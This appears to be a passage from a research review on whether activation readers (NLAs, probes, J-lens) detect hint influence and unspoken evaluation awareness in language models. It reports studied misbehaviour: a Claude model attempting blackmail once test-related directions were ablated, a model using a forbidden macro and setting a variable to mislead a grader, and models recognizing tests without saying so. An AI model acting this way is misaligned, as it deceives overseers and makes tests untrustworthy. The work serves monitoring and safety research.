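A classifier that counts words could miss an explanation phrased differently each time. This is less of a concern in Denamganaï's study, where a language model read the descriptions, but language models can miss clues too. Sood added the same telltale word to every description of a changed answer and asked a language model to pick that description out of a pair. It was right only 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

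The descriptions predicted a change much better on a second dataset, with an AUROC of 0.829–0.920. This dataset has only 32 distinct claims, against 200 questions in the main one, and its influences succeeded far more often. Sood attributes the higher scores to these differences. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the survey questions as the only evidence for the negative result.

Sood also used this weaker dataset to investigate why the descriptions leave out the influence's effect. Adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked didn't help the reconstructor any more than adding a false one. Sood suggests that training never rewarded such information. But the reconstructor had probably seen few sentences like these in training, so it may not have learned to use them, and training it on descriptions that include them might change the result.

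### A causal label does not make a probe causal

In both studies, the label "the hint changed the answer" comes from an intervention on the prompt, but the probe only predicts that label. A hint is more likely to change an answer when the model has low confidence in it, so a probe could do well by detecting uncertainty. It could also detect a conflict between the hint and the answer the model would otherwise give. Either signal could be useful for monitoring even if the hint does not affect the answer through it.

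Finding that route would take a patching experiment. For example, one could replace the value along the probe's direction with the value from the run without the hint, then check whether D returns to B. Until then, the probes show only predictive content about the hint's effect, which is enough to establish that the readers left out usable information.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

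The hint studies use a few planted influences. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. It samples 30 replies to each prompt. An AI agent then picks out odd behaviour, edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, it treated "max" as the largest possible result, although the function then adds "min". When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused it.

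Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test for readers. A language model receives the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs, it can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. If the tools reveal what causes the behaviour, the predictions should be more accurate in these runs. The table shows the AUROC of the predictions on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B.

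| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more consultations or more token positions made no difference, and Qwen3-8B gave the same result as the target.

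The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the edits that had a real effect and 10% of those that didn't. Most changes were to "no effect", so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits with a real effect and rose from 74% to 81% on the rest.

The NLA's text usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it included a claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that had an effect and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to a prediction made from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already available from the conversation.

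In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't said which one. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. Changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing xqc. Without the NLA, the predictor had correctly predicted that the default mattered.

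Tools of the same kind have helped find secrets that researchers trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation, so a reader only has to name it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the reader has to supply the link between that cause and the behaviour. Current readers seldom do this. The test excludes patching and steering because they would come close to running the experiment itself. It therefore doesn't show what researchers could learn by combining a reader with such interventions.

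A reader might still suggest causes that nobody had thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA this way, for example to trace replies in the wrong language to badly translated training data. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from that study to two older Claude models, without the causes, and asked for five guesses per attempt. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Someone must also work out which guess is right, and in the CHIVE test the readers didn't help with this.

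## Evaluation awareness measured in four ways

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that an interaction is a test rather than real use. It matters because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave after release, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Nobody can observe this internal state directly, and researchers cannot check a reader's answer about it by running the model again on an edited prompt, as they could in the hint and CHIVE experiments.

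Researchers therefore rely on four kinds of stand-in, which count different things as awareness:

| Measure | What counts as awareness |
|---|---|
| The model's own words | The model says that this may be a test, either unprompted (spoken awareness) or when someone asks (self-report) |
| Probe | The activation lies towards the "test" end of a direction |
| Activations put into words | A trained reader, such as an NLA, refers to a test, or the J-lens gives words such as "fictional" and "simulation" high scores |
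| Ablation | Removing the suspected awareness changes what the model does |

A probe measures predictive content, ablation tests for causal content, and the other two measures concern verbalizable content. Reconstructive content is involved only through the NLA's training, because FVE is computed over the whole activation and can't measure awareness in particular.

### What the model says, unprompted and when asked

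Developers usually have a language model search another model's written reasoning for statements such as "this is clearly a test". If a new model writes fewer such statements, it may recognize fewer tests, or it may recognize them without writing that down.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked after an interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 would seem less aware than Opus 4.5 if judged by its unprompted statements.

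One problem with asking the model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, is that a follow-up question lets it combine clues that it had not combined while answering. Asking also relies on the model to answer honestly.

Bai compared self-reports with two trained readers, an activation oracle and an NLA, on Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 examples from each of three test sets: sycophancy, difficult reasoning and harmful requests. Self-reports indicated evaluation awareness most often, while the oracle and the NLA each did so in under 5% of cases. The oracle indicated awareness more often than self-reports did in Qwen3-8B, but less often in Gemma 2 9B.

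These rates don't show which method is most accurate. Every example came from a test, so a model that always answered "very likely" would get a perfect score. Measuring how often each method raises a false alarm would have required ordinary conversations as well. The NLA also received no question, as in Bai's story comparison, so its description had to mention the subject unprompted.

### Probes and the format of a test

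*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes by subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, and chose the best one for each dataset using a separate set of questions. They compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

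These controls don't rule out a probe that recognizes the format of a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite real users' prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, and the other on all four kinds.

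| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to the layout of the questions rather than their style.

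The second probe's score of 100% suggests that it learned to recognize the dataset, because the opening line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The labels also record where a prompt came from rather than how the model interpreted it. A model may reasonably take a multiple-choice question for a test, even if the question started as a real request. The standard probe's 94.5% would then accurately reflect how the model interpreted the prompts, despite being wrong about their origin.

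Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reduced the format problem by building their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested how well the direction separated real conversations from honesty benchmark prompts in six open models. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, but it fell below chance at some layers. The two sets of test prompts also still differed in topic, style and length.

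The models rarely mentioned a test. A judge model scored at least 93.9% of each model's replies 0 on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and random directions reached similar peak correlations.

Spoken awareness is rare, which limits how high this correlation can be. In the model that expresses awareness most often, 6.1% of replies score above zero, so even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. In the model that expresses it least often, the share is 0.17% and the limit is about 0.07. An AUROC for spoken awareness would be easier to interpret because it doesn't have this limit.

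Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the probe direction. Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many edits produced empty replies. The direction can therefore make some models talk about tests even though it barely predicts when they do so on their own. Some edits were as large as an average activation. A direction built from the word "evaluator" may also simply encourage a model to mention evaluators.

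### NLA-measured awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses, produced an NLA description for each token, and had a grader check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

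NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a blackmail scenario in which the model works as an email assistant and learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair.

The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had detected the topic rather than a belief about the situation. With only 50 sessions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. One flagged description is also enough to count a transcript as aware, which magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence.

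In the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure fell below the spoken rate, so it must have missed transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the model discussed the test in only a small part of them. If the model discusses the test in 40 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about 60% of the time.

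Sampling more tokens might not solve the problem, because even descriptions of tokens next to the model's statement of awareness did not mention a test. An NLA can miss awareness that is plain from the text, so a transcript with no flagged descriptions isn't evidence that the model was unaware.

### Three manipulations and one objection

Since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare the NLA's output with the model's true belief, they changed conditions that should affect that belief:

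- **Tests and real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on transcripts from real use.
- **Steering.** They subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism edits.** They had Claude rewrite test prompts to resemble real requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. On eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

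Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The manipulations show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and real use, but they don't show that this is a belief about being tested.

The objection applies most clearly to the realism edits and the comparison with real use, because both change how artificial a prompt looks along with how likely it is to be a test. Steering does not change the prompt, but the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the activations they gave the NLA still contained this vector, a description that mentions a test may show only that the NLA can read the vector.

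A second reader, the J-lens, gave similar results. In an appendix, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures awareness by how strongly the J-lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. Steering moved this score in the expected direction on all six evaluations, and realism edits lowered it on all eleven, significantly on eight. The score also ranked positions the NLA flagged above others, with an AUC of 0.853.

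This agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's text is pure invention. But it doesn't resolve the objection, because "fictional" and "simulation" can describe any artificial scene, not just a test, so both methods could be detecting artificiality. A better manipulation would change only a statement about whether the prompt is a test.

### Removing awareness from the blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail scenario. As the model read the emails, the J-lens picked up "leverage" and "scandal", but also "fake" and "fictional". Even if these words are ambiguous, researchers can test whether the corresponding directions affect behaviour.

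They chose 28 words and word fragments that suggested an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "testing". They removed the matching J-lens directions at every token position in the layers where the lens is informative, then ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
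| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The method itself partly explains the drop in spoken awareness, since J-lens vectors are directions that make a model more likely to say certain words. The rise in blackmail is more informative because none of the 28 words refers to blackmail. The rise is also unlikely to be due to chance, because if the ablation had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 experiments.

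The result shows that these directions help prevent blackmail in this scenario, but it is less clear that they do so by representing a test. The removed directions also cover falsehood and fiction in general, and removing many directions at once could impair the model's judgement in other ways. Removing an equal number of unrelated J-lens directions would help rule out general damage. Removing only the directions for test-related words, or only those for fiction-related words, would show which concept matters.

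In the other 167 ablated runs, the model didn't attempt blackmail and usually explained that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. Its good behaviour therefore doesn't depend entirely on the removed directions. It still might not refuse in a real situation, because it could have recognized the test through directions that the J-lens misses. Its explanation is also a self-report, which may not describe what caused the refusal.

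The experiment also shows how a test score can mislead. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs, but the rate rose to about 7% once the researchers had removed the directions.

### A model trained to mark tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behaves this way. They then trained it further by rewarding responses that included the symbol without discussing it.

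The table shows how often the symbol appeared. In the first column, the system prompt told the model only that it belonged to this family. In the other columns, the prompt also said whether the interaction was an evaluation.

| Prompts | Nothing more | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
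| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The NLA validation lacked this kind of manipulation. The MMLU questions looked equally artificial in all three columns, but the symbol almost disappeared when the system prompt denied that they were a test. The symbol therefore doesn't just mark artificial questions, although it may mark what the system prompt says rather than what the model believes.

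A reply without the symbol also doesn't show that the model failed to recognize a test. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model uses tools, the symbol appeared only 6.3% of the time even when the prompt said this was an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether readers could predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They built the readers from the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Over four datasets, the median AUC was 0.661 for the best of ten probes, 0.717 for the best of 22 J-lens scores, and 0.632 for the best activation oracle setting. On one dataset, all three were close to chance. Choosing the best version of each method after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

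The readers may have failed because training changed how the model represents tests, or because the symbol is a poor label for awareness. A new probe trained directly on the symbol would show whether the activations contain the information in linear form. Without that comparison, the results show only the limits of readers built in advance, the kind an auditor would have when examining a new model.

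One direction had no predictive value, but steering with it changed how often the symbol appeared. The direction came from the same 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, and its median AUC just before the model began to reason was 0.485, about chance. Adding it across six layers raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%.

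### Current use in monitoring

Unspoken awareness is one case of a wider problem for *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor a model is to have another language model review its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

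Monitoring matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents in which systems did not, including one during the institute's own testing. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Activation readers could supply evidence that a model's written reasoning leaves out, and Anthropic has used NLAs in audits before releasing models. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable to indicate that it had used none. Its output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions included one and described the variable as a way to mislead it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future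 audits. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other methods. For now, a description that mentions a test is a good reason to investigate a transcript, but the other checks are still needed when no test is mentioned.
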